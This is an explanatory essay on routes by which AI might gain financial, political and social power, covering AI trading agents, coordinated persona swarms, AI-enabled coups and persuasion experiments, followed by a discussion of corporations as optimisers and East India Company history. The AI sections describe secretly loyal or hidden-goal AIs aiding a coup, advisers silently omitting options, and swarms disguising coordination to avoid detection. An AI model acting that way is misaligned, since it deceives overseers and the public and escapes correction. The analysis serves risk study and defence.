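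Truth Terminal had only limited control over this fortune. Ayrey approves its posts, choosing from several the model generates. He has also set up an organisation to own its wallets until AIs can legally own property.

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent that could send money itself. Its creator, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave it $50,000 in February 2026 and told it to turn this into $1 million, ForkLog reports. Strangers created a token with the bot's name and gave it 5% of the supply. When a user of X asked for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus, the bot mistakenly sent its entire holding of the token. ForkLog values the transfer at about $250,000, but the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives a figure of $441,000. The recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens because there were too few buyers, according to Crypto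 News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*.

Both agents got most of their wealth from people who hoped to profit from the attention, not from trading well, so it was social power turned into money. The political scientist Kevin Munger told Walker that people would soon use tools like Truth Terminal "to convince people to send their owners money".

These sums are also tiny by the standards of finance. In *Financial Management is Moving From Human Hands to AI Agents*, the blogger kevsilk made an "educated guess" that AI agents manage around $200 million in decentralised finance, meaning lending and trading services that run as programs on a blockchain. That figure overstates the agents' own wealth, because it counts money they manage, not just money they own.

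A single AI that started this small would need a long time to build a fortune. If it had $1 million and earned 50% a year, which hardly any investor manages for long, it would take 17 years to reach $1 billion. It could grow faster by managing other people's money, but its clients could withdraw it. It would also attract attention, because large orders move prices and, in the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's shares normally has to disclose it.

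A thousand agents with $1 million each would have $1 billion between them from the start, and none would attract much attention. Twenty of them could each buy 1% of the same company and stay below the 5% disclosure threshold. American law counts buyers who act together as one owner, but regulators would first have to discover that the agents were acting together. If the agents weren't coordinating, they would own a fifth of the company without controlling it, because they might vote against each other. The swarm's money gives it power as a group only if its members coordinate, and coordination leaves evidence, such as accounts that always buy and vote alike.

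Copies of one model would tend to spot the same bargains and bid up the price, so a thousand of them would probably earn much less than a thousand times what one could. Every agent would need a person or company to hold shares or ordinary bank accounts on its behalf. A large swarm might need hundreds of these intermediaries, any of whom could become suspicious or keep the money.

### Advice, lobbying and office

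An AI is unlikely to gain much power by holding office in its own name. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, but he remained responsible for it.

Giving advice is a more plausible route. Suppose a minister has an AI summarise the options for every decision. The minister's staff check the first hundred summaries, find them accurate and stop checking. The minister still signs everything, but the AI now decides which options the minister sees, and nobody would notice if it left one out.

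If one AI advised every ministry, the opposition and the newspapers, its biases would affect all sides of a debate. A second opinion from another department wouldn't help, because the same AI would have written it. But the AI would have to earn the trust of all these clients, and a single exposed deception could destroy that trust everywhere. If officials used many AIs from different developers, they could compare the advice, so each AI would find it harder to steer them unnoticed. But if one of these AIs were caught cheating, the swarm would lose only that adviser.

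The companies that supply the AI might gain more from its persuasiveness than the AI itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They could do this even if both sides had equal access to the best models.

Swarms have a clearer advantage where officials pay attention to how many people hold a view. American federal agencies, for instance, usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. The 2017 repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, drew more than 22 million comments. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. These fakes predated today's AI agents, and many used the same few templates, which made them easier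 to spot. AI agents could give every invented citizen a different story and plausible answers to follow-up questions.

Agencies could require commenters to prove their identity, or ignore the number of comments and consider only the arguments. A swarm could still send thousands of distinct arguments, and agencies have to respond to the significant ones, so the swarm might be able to delay a rule even if it couldn't get one adopted.

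### Coups with loyal AIs

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a much faster route to political power, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. The group would no longer need human soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help or might warn others.

The danger is greatest if the AIs in an army or government are loyal to its leader rather than to the law. Someone with access to the training process could also build in a secret loyalty, which the AIs might pass on to the successors they help develop. A small group might also have sole access to AIs that excel at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

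Replacing people with copies of one AI could make a coup much easier to keep secret. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 stay silent is only 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI replace the officers and all respond in the same way, the plotters face a single 5% risk, so their chance of avoiding exposure rises to 95%. The same uniformity would protect the public if the developer had reliably trained the AI to refuse, because none of the copies would help.

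Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to check AIs for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with coups. They also want several parties to have access to the most powerful systems. A market of AIs with many owners would help for the same reason, because other people's AIs could detect a coup plot and defend against it.

It is hard to say whether a successful coup of this kind would give power to people or to AI, because both outcomes would look the same on the day of the coup, perhaps even to the new ruler. If the AIs kept obeying, the ruler would be a human dictator with unusually reliable subordinates. But the ruler would have removed most of the people who could switch the AIs off or check what they were doing. AIs with a hidden goal would have good reason to help such a ruler into office and then stop obeying.

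Better alignment doesn't fully solve this problem. Someone planning a coup would want an AI that perfectly serves its owner. An AI that refuses unlawful orders is safer, but it has to judge which orders are lawful, and a government with an automated army would depend on that judgement. This would give the AI some political power, though most people would probably prefer this arrangement to an army that obeyed any order.

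### One AI against expert persuaders

The evidence for social power is much stronger, and the best comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. They ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 paid online participants. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The policy conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

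The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

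| Persuaders | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage held on all ten issues, and none of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

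Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limits cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit).

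Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Officials who take advice from AI face the same problem. At five minutes per claim, checking a single conversation would take three hours.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. People might be harder to persuade with more than £1 at stake.

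Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

If an AI had one such conversation with 10% of a country's adults and influenced nobody else, average agreement across the population would rise by about 1.3 points immediately, but only 0.2 points of that rise would remain several months later. That could matter just before a very close referendum, but it would not transform a country's politics. A lasting effect would probably require regular conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

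Reaching people could also be harder than persuading them. The participants were paid to talk to a stranger for a quarter of an hour, which few voters would do for free. If people did agree to talk, an AI with enough computing power could hold a million 14-minute conversations in an afternoon. The same conversations would take one person about 130 years of full-time work.

### What many personas add

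A single AI could have those million conversations without a swarm. Coordinated personas would also make it look as if many people had reached the same opinion independently. This is the central worry of *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared aim while varying their wording. The accounts adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

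Agreement is good evidence only if people reach it independently. Suppose someone has no view on a question and thinks each stranger online has a 60% chance of being right about it. If ten strangers independently give the same answer, that answer is about 98% likely to be right. If one operator controls all ten accounts, their agreement counts as only one opinion, so the answer is still just 60% likely to be right. A reader who doesn't know about the operator will be far too confident, even if none of the posts is especially persuasive.

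Personas can also build trust over months before they try to change anyone's mind. They can test different messages in different communities and copy whatever works. They can gang up on a journalist or politician, adjusting the abuse to the person's replies, until their target withdraws from public life.

Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues present no experiment of their own. They cite evidence that AI-generated text can change deeply held beliefs in the laboratory, and that deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, whose hundreds of near-identical websites attract few human readers. Its main purpose seems to be getting its claims into the training data of future AI models.

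They warn of larger harms that have not been shown to follow. Swarms, they say, could create a false consensus across a whole society, or spread so many doubts about courts and electoral commissions that people accept emergency rule. They call these claims conditional because much depends on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

The main example Schroeder and colleagues give from before generative AI is a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of such human-run campaigns, which were slow and expensive. AI could plausibly make the messages cheaper and better, but a swarm would still have to reach people outside a small audience.

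Walker reports that researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI bots on a Reddit forum to see whether they could change users' political views, and that the results suggested such influence could be powerful. But these results don't show that a coordinated group of bots persuades people better than one bot does. Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they tested only one partner at a time.

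One unified AI could run all the personas. It would have an advantage over a swarm of agents with different owners, which might argue for opposite sides. Agents can converge on a convention without a plan, as in the naming game, but they need to coordinate to push a chosen message.

Coordination also exposes the accounts, because platforms look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. AI personas would vary their language and posting times to avoid this. Platforms may not look very hard, since fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose constant monitoring with public audits, and optional tools to let users hide posts that probably come from a swarm.

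Users might also protect themselves by trusting only private groups, established news outlets or famous people. This would limit what a swarm could do but make it harder for ordinary people to be heard. Some operators might want to be caught, because once people know that swarms exist, they start to doubt real speakers too.

The table shows what seems likely to be the main bottleneck for each kind of power.

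| | One unified AI | A swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Financial power | Time: a fortune takes years to build, and others can see it growing | Legal standing: agents need people or companies to hold shares and bank accounts for them |
| Political power | Trust: officials or coup plotters must rely on it without checking | Detection: officials can discount fake citizens once they find the common source |
| Social power | Time: the effect of one conversation mostly fades within months | Detection: a false consensus works only while the coordination stays hidden |

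## Is a company an optimising algorithm with people as its parts?

Companies already have the money, connections and audiences that an AI would have to acquire. Several writers think companies also resemble AIs because a company is an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that turns information into decisions, run on people instead of chips. If that algorithm searches for the highest profit, companies are optimisers, and we can learn how powerful artificial optimisers behave from a few centuries of business history. We can learn less about AI from that history if companies mostly muddle through.

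### Machines of flesh and blood

The idea is older than the computer. In *The Handover* (2023), the political scientist David Runciman recounts how Thomas Hobbes began *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the state as an "artificial man" and comparing it to a watch, which moves by itself because of its springs and wheels. Writing just after the English Civil War, Hobbes feared endless disagreement more than he feared bad rulers, so he wanted a state that would keep working even with a fool in charge.

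The mathematician Norbert Wiener extended the idea to companies. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and explained it to general readers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). In the book, he warns against letting a machine decide how we act before we have examined the principles it follows. He applies the same warning to organisations that use people as "cogs and levers and rods" instead of as responsible human beings, because he thinks it matters little that the parts are flesh and blood. His examples are bureaus, vast laboratories, armies and corporations. He compares them to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story. The paw grants a couple's wish for £200 by killing their son, and his employer pays them that sum in compensation.

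Wiener claims that an organisation becomes a machine to the extent that it uses people as parts. He doesn't say that every company uses people this way.

Two science fiction writers gave the idea its best-known modern form within two weeks of each other in December 2017. Ted Chiang's essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that pursues strawberry picking so single-mindedly that it covers the whole Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such an AI could outwit everyone yet never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that we already live among machines that lack this kind of insight, which we call corporations. He concedes that corporations are run by people who are presumably capable of insight, but argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

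Chiang ends by asking companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. This request would be pointless if a company were a fixed algorithm, so he must think the people inside a company can change what it does.

Charles Stross went further in a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, published as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). He called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. Companies have goals and act on them. A company keeps an employee only as long as the employee can do the job, and can replace them much as a body replaces its cells. It can even remove a chief executive who damages it.

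Stross also compares companies to the "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because it has no other goal. He argues that whether a company sells beer or life insurance, it has to bring in money, or it goes bust or a bigger company takes it over. Stross says revenue is as vital to companies as breathing is to mammals. But mammals don't breathe as much as they can, and a company can likewise need money without maximising it.

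He makes two concessions that his phrase "slow AI" tends to obscure. The first is that a company, unlike the paperclip maximiser, has several agendas at once: its official purpose, profit, expansion into new areas, and whatever the person currently in charge wants. The second is that his example of something that really resembles a paperclip maximiser is the car industry together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, rather than a single company.

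Chiang thought that fears of superintelligent AI reflect Silicon Valley more than AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) objects that a likeness between companies and AI can't show this. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, since both work by fusion, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that people will never build others. Even if companies are a kind of AI, computers could still become a more dangerous kind.

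Runciman made the comparison at an AI conference in *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017), and he develops it more carefully in his book. There he calls Hobbes's state an "artificial agent", something that people have made and that acts in the world. He argues that it isn't really a robot, because nobody can see or touch it. It might be an algorithm in the way that a recipe is, since nobody can eat a recipe but following one produces food. He doubts that it is an AI, because Hobbes never suggests that the state can think, and believed that groups were usually stupider than their members. Runciman thinks modern states and companies are machine-like because they can work regardless of which people they have to work with.

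### The argument in four premises

These writers don't set out their reasoning in steps, but the claim that companies are optimising algorithms seems to need four premises:

1. A company has a goal, usually profit.
2. Its rules turn information into decisions.
3. It can replace its people without changing those decisions much.
4. Competition keeps the companies that pursue profit best.

If a company's rules determine its decisions, whoever its employees are, the company is an algorithm. It is also an optimiser only if following the rules involves searching for the most profitable option, or if competition does the searching by removing companies with worse rules. A company could easily be an algorithm without being an optimiser, just as following a recipe produces the same cake every time without any search for the best cake.

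### A rule that any manager can apply

A common investment rule shows how a company can decide something in the same way whoever works there. Suppose that a company can spend $100 on a machine that will bring in $60 at the end of each of the next two years. That is $120 in total, but later money is worth less than money now, because the company could have earned a return on it in the meantime. If the company requires a return of 10% a year, it divides the first year's $60 by 1.1 and the second year's by 1.1 twice:

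60/1.1 + 60/1.1² = 54.5 + 49.6 = 104.1

The future income is worth $104.10 today, which is more than the machine costs, so the company buys the machine. If the required return is 15%, the same income is worth only 52.2 + 45.4 = $97.50, so the company doesn't buy it. Any manager who can use a spreadsheet will get the same answers, so replacing one manager with another wouldn't change the decision.

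Some real companies have come close to this. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March reduced the pricing in one department of a large store to a few simple rules. For ordinary goods, the department divided the cost by 0.6 and rounded the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $12 would sell for $19.95. When they tested their model on a sample of nearly 200 ordinary prices, it predicted about 95% of them to the penny.

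The pricing rule is excellent evidence that a company can make decisions by following rules, but poor evidence that the company optimises, because the rule doesn't include how badly customers want the item or what competitors charge.

The investment rule also leaves more to judgement than it seems to, because somebody has to forecast the $60. At a required return of 15%, the machine is worth buying if it brings in about $61.50 a year or more, so a manager who forecasts $62 will get it and one who forecasts $60 won't. Two honest and competent people could easily differ by that much, and a manager who wants to run a bigger department has a reason to choose the higher figure. If head office responded by cutting every forecast by a tenth, managers who found out could raise their forecasts to compensate. A forecast of $69 would still come to about $62 after the cut.

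The machine example illustrates a complaint in *The UFAI among us*, an online essay whose title refers to "unfriendly AI". Its author thinks most readers already belong to an AI with human components, a corporation, but not a very good one. Corporations pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. Every manager is told the exact required return of 15%, but head office receives only a single number, which the manager may have adjusted, in place of everything the manager knows about the machine, the customers and the competition.

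The economist Masahiko Aoki had a more favourable view of how companies process information. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) explains that he described the firm as a distributed computer. Each department responds as well as it can to its own information and to what the other departments are doing, and the firm acts coherently when the responses fit together. These responses can also reinforce each other. If the factory installs faster machines, for example, the sales team gains more by winning extra orders, and those orders make the machines more worthwhile. Nobody at the top needs to know everything for this to work, but each department needs a reason to respond in the company's interest.

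A company can survive the loss of almost any manager, as Stross says, but its decisions may change when the manager goes. For *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers as they moved from one large American company to another. They found that managers took recognisable habits with them, such as a taste for buying other companies or for borrowing, so companies' rules don't make all the decisions.

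### Do companies try to maximise profit?

Some economists were unimpressed by the science fiction writers. Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) appeared the day after Chiang's essay and called it "an incoherent mess". But economists have disagreed since at least 1950 about whether companies maximise profit.

Armen Alchian's argument that year, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, doesn't require managers to maximise anything. Nobody can know in advance which decision will earn the most, but companies that make losses eventually close, whatever their managers intended, and the profitable ones remain. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the people on that road are still moving. They chose it by luck, though an observer might take them for skilled planners.

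Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that economists can treat companies as if they maximised profit, because a company that strayed far from doing so would probably not stay in business for long. He compared this to treating the leaves on a tree as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible, though no leaf calculates anything.

Alchian's argument supports a somewhat weaker claim. He stressed that a company survives by making a profit, even if it isn't the largest profit possible. If a town has two bakeries and both waste flour, both can stay open for decades. Competition removes companies that are much worse than their rivals, so how close the survivors come to maximising profit depends on how good the best rivals are and how quickly they can expand.

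Herbert Simon, who also helped to write one of the first AI programs, doubted that companies even look for the highest profit. In the 1950s he proposed that they "satisfice", meaning that they choose the first option that is good enough. Suppose that a supermarket chain wants a site for a new shop that will earn at least $1 million a year. The first site it inspects would earn $700,000 and the second $900,000. The third would earn $1.1 million, so the chain buys it and stops looking, even though the tenth site on its list would have earned $1.4 million.

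A defender of maximisation can reply that the chain was right to stop if further inspections would have cost more than they were likely to gain. Simon answered that the chain would have to know a great deal about the sites it hadn't visited to work out the best moment to stop. A target of $1 million spares the chain that calculation.

Algorithms can satisfice, so a company that satisfices can still be one. Satisficing does weaken the comparison with the paperclip maximiser, because an AI whose goal was a set number of paperclips would stop once it had them. But the difference may be smaller over long periods. Simon thought that targets rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. A company that easily reaches 5% growth may aim for 8% the next year, and after 20 years of this an outsider might struggle to tell it from a maximiser.

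### Whose goal does a company pursue?

Simon's supermarket chain has a clear goal, but Cyert and March thought that companies often don't, because they are coalitions of people who want different things. The sales department wants large stocks so that it never has to turn a customer away. The finance department wants small stocks because stock ties up money. Factory managers want long, steady production runs, whatever is selling.

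Cyert and March observed that companies more often deal with one complaint at a time than work out, say, the stock level that would earn the most overall. A company might fill its warehouse after a year of customers angry about shortages, then empty it again after a year of high storage costs. Each decision makes sense as a response to the latest problem, but together they don't maximise any one thing. In good years the company can also avoid conflict by giving everyone a little more than it has to, such as comfortable budgets or spare staff. Cyert and March called this "organisational slack". The company can cut this slack in a crisis, which is one reason companies in trouble can often find savings that nobody had looked for the year before.

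*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, is the best-known treatment of the principal-agent problem in companies, which it describes as a conflict between managers and owners. If a founder owns a whole company and spends $100,000 of its money on a private box at a stadium, she loses the full $100,000. If she sells 90% of the shares and keeps running the company, the box costs her only $10,000, because the other shareholders pay the rest. She will then buy it even if it is worth only $15,000 to her.

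Investors expect this, so they pay less for the shares, which gives the founder a reason to accept auditors, an independent board or pay that depends on profits. Jensen and Meckling identified three costs: what the owners spend watching the manager, what the manager spends reassuring the owners, and the loss that remains after both. Owners stop adding supervision when more of it would cost more than it saves, so some waste remains even if everyone is perfectly rational.

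Jensen and Meckling concluded that it is misleading to ask what a company wants. They pointed out that nobody thinks the wheat market has intentions, and in their view a company is also a network of agreements between people with intentions of their own. List would disagree, because he treats a firm as an agent if that best explains its behaviour. But even on his account, the members' own aims can make a firm much worse at pursuing its goal.

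Stross's comparison with the cells of a body doesn't fit well. With few exceptions, a body's cells carry the same genes and die when the body does, so they have almost nothing to gain at its expense. An employee can gain at the company's expense, for example by taking a bribe from a supplier or leaving for a rival with a list of the best customers.

Outsiders who infer a company's goal from what it does can also mistake a means for an end. Chiang argues that Facebook's goal is to show people advertisements, since it could have sold an ad-free version and didn't. But advertising may have been more profitable. In 2023 its parent company, Meta, began to sell ad-free subscriptions in Europe, where regulators had objected to how it used people's data for advertising. This suggests that the company's goal was money rather than advertising, though it doesn't show that Meta was earning as much as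 it could.

### How much profit do companies miss?

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow estimated how much profit retail chains miss by charging similar prices in all their stores. Their *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019) uses sales records from 73 American chains of food shops, drugstores and general discount stores. Most of these chains charge almost the same price for a product everywhere, even though their stores may serve both rich and poor neighbourhoods and some face far more competition than others. The economists estimated how strongly each store's customers react to prices and calculated what the store should have charged to maximise profit. They concluded that the median chain gives up about $16 million in profit a year.

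Such a mistake can last because profit changes slowly near its peak. A company can get its prices quite badly wrong before the error puts it at a serious disadvantage to its rivals, especially if they are making the same error. Let e be the percentage by which a store's sales fall when it raises a price by 1%. If e is the same at every price, a store that buys a product for $1 earns the most by charging e/(e − 1) dollars. Suppose a chain has two stores, one where e is 2 and the best price is $2.00, and one where e is 3 and the best price is $1.50. If the chain charges $1.75 at both, the first store loses only 2% of the profit it could have made on the product, and the second loses about 5.5%.

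DellaVigna and Gentzkow also found evidence in favour of optimisation. Average prices differed between chains by roughly as much as their model recommended, so the typical chain seems to get its general price level about right but fails to adjust it from store to store. People in the industry often blamed managers' inertia for uniform prices, but they also mentioned the chain's image. If shoppers would resent paying more than people across town, uniform prices could be closer to the best policy than the $16 million figure implies.

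Such excuses are harder to find for the textile firms near Mumbai that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). The 17 firms were large and owned 28 plants. The researchers randomly chose some plants to receive five months of free consulting, while a control group received only a one-month assessment. The consultants recommended 38 practices, most of them basic, such as recording defects, maintaining the looms regularly and tracking yarn stock.

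Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The researchers estimated that this was worth over $300,000 a year to each plant, and that the same advice would probably have cost a firm about $250,000 on the open market. Even at a required return of 15%, the advice would have paid for itself within a year. But a firm can apply an investment rule only to projects that somebody proposes, and nobody had proposed this one. Owners hadn't heard of some of the practices and didn't believe that others would make a difference.

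Bloom and colleagues think that better-run firms hadn't driven worse-run ones out of business largely because trusted managers were scarce. Owners feared theft and were reluctant to let anyone outside the family run a plant, so the number of male relatives limited how far a firm could grow. A well-managed firm with two brothers in charge might never become large enough to take its rivals' customers.

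A small experiment in one Indian industry can't show how companies behave everywhere. Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed 732 manufacturing firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and reported in 2007 that bad management was more common where competition was weak. Competition therefore seems to improve companies, or at least to remove some of the bad ones. But it leaves large differences even in rich countries. Chad Syverson calculated that in the typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th.

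### Can companies evolve?

Competition could still turn companies into optimisers if it went on for long enough. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without foresight, so perhaps a few centuries of bankruptcies could produce very efficient companies. In his 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this reasoning is too loose. He was replying to a writer who expected natural selection wherever competitors for limited resources can pass on their characteristics.

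Yudkowsky wanted people to ask how much selection there is, and he used Price's equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to do so. Harré gives a version for companies:

average fitness × change in average performance = covariance between companies + average covariance within companies

Fitness here means how much a company, or a person or practice inside it, grows or spreads. The covariance between companies is positive if the companies that perform better also grow more. The covariance within companies is positive if the people and practices that help most also spread more. It can be negative, for example if a company promotes its smoothest talkers instead of its best engineers. Competition between companies could then raise average performance while office politics lowered it.

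This version of the equation also assumes that whatever spreads stays the same as it spreads. Yudkowsky doubted this. Selection adds up over time only if descendants closely resemble their ancestors, as they do in biology because cells copy DNA with very few errors. Companies compete, sometimes fail, and occasionally produce offspring by spinning off a division. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a spin-off can't copy them. If spin-offs several generations later hardly resemble the original company, they will have lost whatever made it successful.

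Suppose, for illustration, that the companies that survive each generation are 10% better than average, and that new companies inherit a fifth of this advantage. The average then improves by 2% a generation and is 22% higher after ten generations. If new companies inherited the whole advantage, the average would rise by 10% a generation and be 159% higher after ten. AI models are closer to this second case, because a computer can copy them exactly.

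Ten generations of companies may also take two centuries. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by 2017. If a generation lasts 20 years, an improvement of 22% over ten generations is only about 0.1% a year, and even the 159% that comes from perfect copying is less than 0.5% a year.

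The writer Gwern Branwen makes a similar argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. He asks why one superbly efficient company from 50 years ago hasn't copied itself into every industry and driven everyone else out. He answers that companies vary and competition selects among them, but that they can't replicate. A company consists of people and has no equivalent of DNA from which someone could build another just like it, and it may not even stay the same as it ages.

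This seems to contradict Runciman, who says that replicability is the most important difference between modern states and companies and their ancient forerunners, but he is probably talking about something different. A lawyer can set up a company with shares, a board and audited accounts almost anywhere, and the *Handover* argument requires only that this general form spreads. Yudkowsky and Gwern are asking whether the particular skills that made one company better than its rivals spread with it.

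About nine years after the experiment in Indian textile firms began, Bloom and colleagues found that the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. Managers had left, and directors were too busy to keep the practices going. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread from one firm to another. This is a small test, but it fits Gwern's argument very well. It also counts against the premise that companies can replace their people without changing much, because these plants lost some practices when managers left.

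Companies copy themselves best when they have simplified what they do. A retail chain can open its hundredth store with the same layout, suppliers, software and training as the other 99. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan studied American retailing in the 1990s and found that nearly all of the growth in labour productivity came from new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed. Stores belonging to large national chains contributed disproportionately. Selection can therefore be powerful and quick when companies can copy themselves accurately. Being so easy to copy may depend partly on simplifications such as the uniform prices that cost the median chain $16 million a year.

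Unlike animals, companies can also improve by imitating others they aren't related to. Alchian thought that managers who couldn't calculate the best policy would copy whatever seemed to work for successful firms. Harré compares a company's routines to genes, but notes that knowledge can pass between organisations as well as down the generations. Imitation can be much faster than waiting for bad companies to fail. But it is unreliable, because outsiders can see that a company is successful more easily than they can see why, and may copy its open-plan office when its success came from its stock control.

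Gwern suggests how selection among companies can be useful even when it works poorly. He treats the economy as two optimisation processes, one inside the other. Inside a company, managers plan and set targets, which is fast, but the targets can be wrong. Outside, the market determines which companies can pay their bills. That test is slow and wasteful, and it gives little idea of what a failed company should have done differently, but misleading internal reports can't help a company pass it for ever. This also helps explain why companies plan so much work internally if markets are so good at organising it, a puzzle the economist Ronald Coase raised in 1937. Planning can be better for everyday decisions as long as the market eventually removes companies whose plans are bad. A company with a lot of cash and few competitors can put off the market's test for decades while optimising for the wrong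 thing, or for nothing in particular.

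## How did corporations gain power, and could an AI use the same legal form?

A company can become powerful without optimising well, because the law gives it advantages that no individual has. It can outlive its founders, pool the money of thousands of strangers, own other companies and claim some constitutional rights. Lawmakers and judges added these advantages over about four centuries, and some lawyers think software could now use them too.

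### The East India Company

On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants, the East India Company, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. A voyage took years and cost more than most merchants could afford to lose, so more than 200 investors together put up about £68,000. In the early decades, investors got their money back, with any profit, after each voyage or group of voyages. From 1657, the Company kept its capital permanently. Investors who wanted to leave had to sell their shares to someone else, so the Company could keep its ships, warehouses and forts.

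In 1661 Charles II allowed the Company to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. In 1757 its troops, led by Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with help from local bankers and a commander who had secretly changed sides. Eight years later the Mughal emperor, who had just lost a war to the Company, granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring regions. The Company could then use Indian taxes to pay Indian soldiers and send them to conquer more land to tax. William Dalrymple writes in *The Anarchy* (2019) that by 1803 the Company had nearly 200,000 soldiers, about twice as many as the British army.

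The people who ran the East India Company often did much better than the Company itself. Clive took £234,000 for himself after Plassey, according to Dalrymple. Other officials in Bengal traded on their own account and went home rich, and the directors in London, about six months away by sea, could do little to stop them. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy. A famine had recently killed millions in Bengal, and the cost of the Company's wars had risen faster than its income.

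Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773 and took more control over it in return. In 1784, a government board began to supervise its rule in India. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and stopped it from trading at all in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territory and army, and the Company closed in 1874.

The company never used its army to resist any of this. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, where Parliament could seize their property or imprison them, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter every 20 years. It had spent heavily on influencing politicians, and in 1695 its governor was sent to the Tower of London in a scandal over its bribes. Its bribes and friends in Parliament delayed the state's takeover but didn't prevent it.

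### How the legal form builds up wealth

Companies no longer have the right to wage war, but they have kept the East India Company's financial advantages. One is that they can last indefinitely. If $1 million grows by 5% a year after inflation, it becomes about $7 million over a 40-year career and about $17 billion over 200 years. People leave their money to heirs, who may divide or waste it. In practice, few companies come close to this growth, because they pay dividends, make mistakes and go bankrupt. The Hudson's Bay Company received its royal charter in 1670 and ruled much of what is now Canada, but it closed its last shops in 2025.

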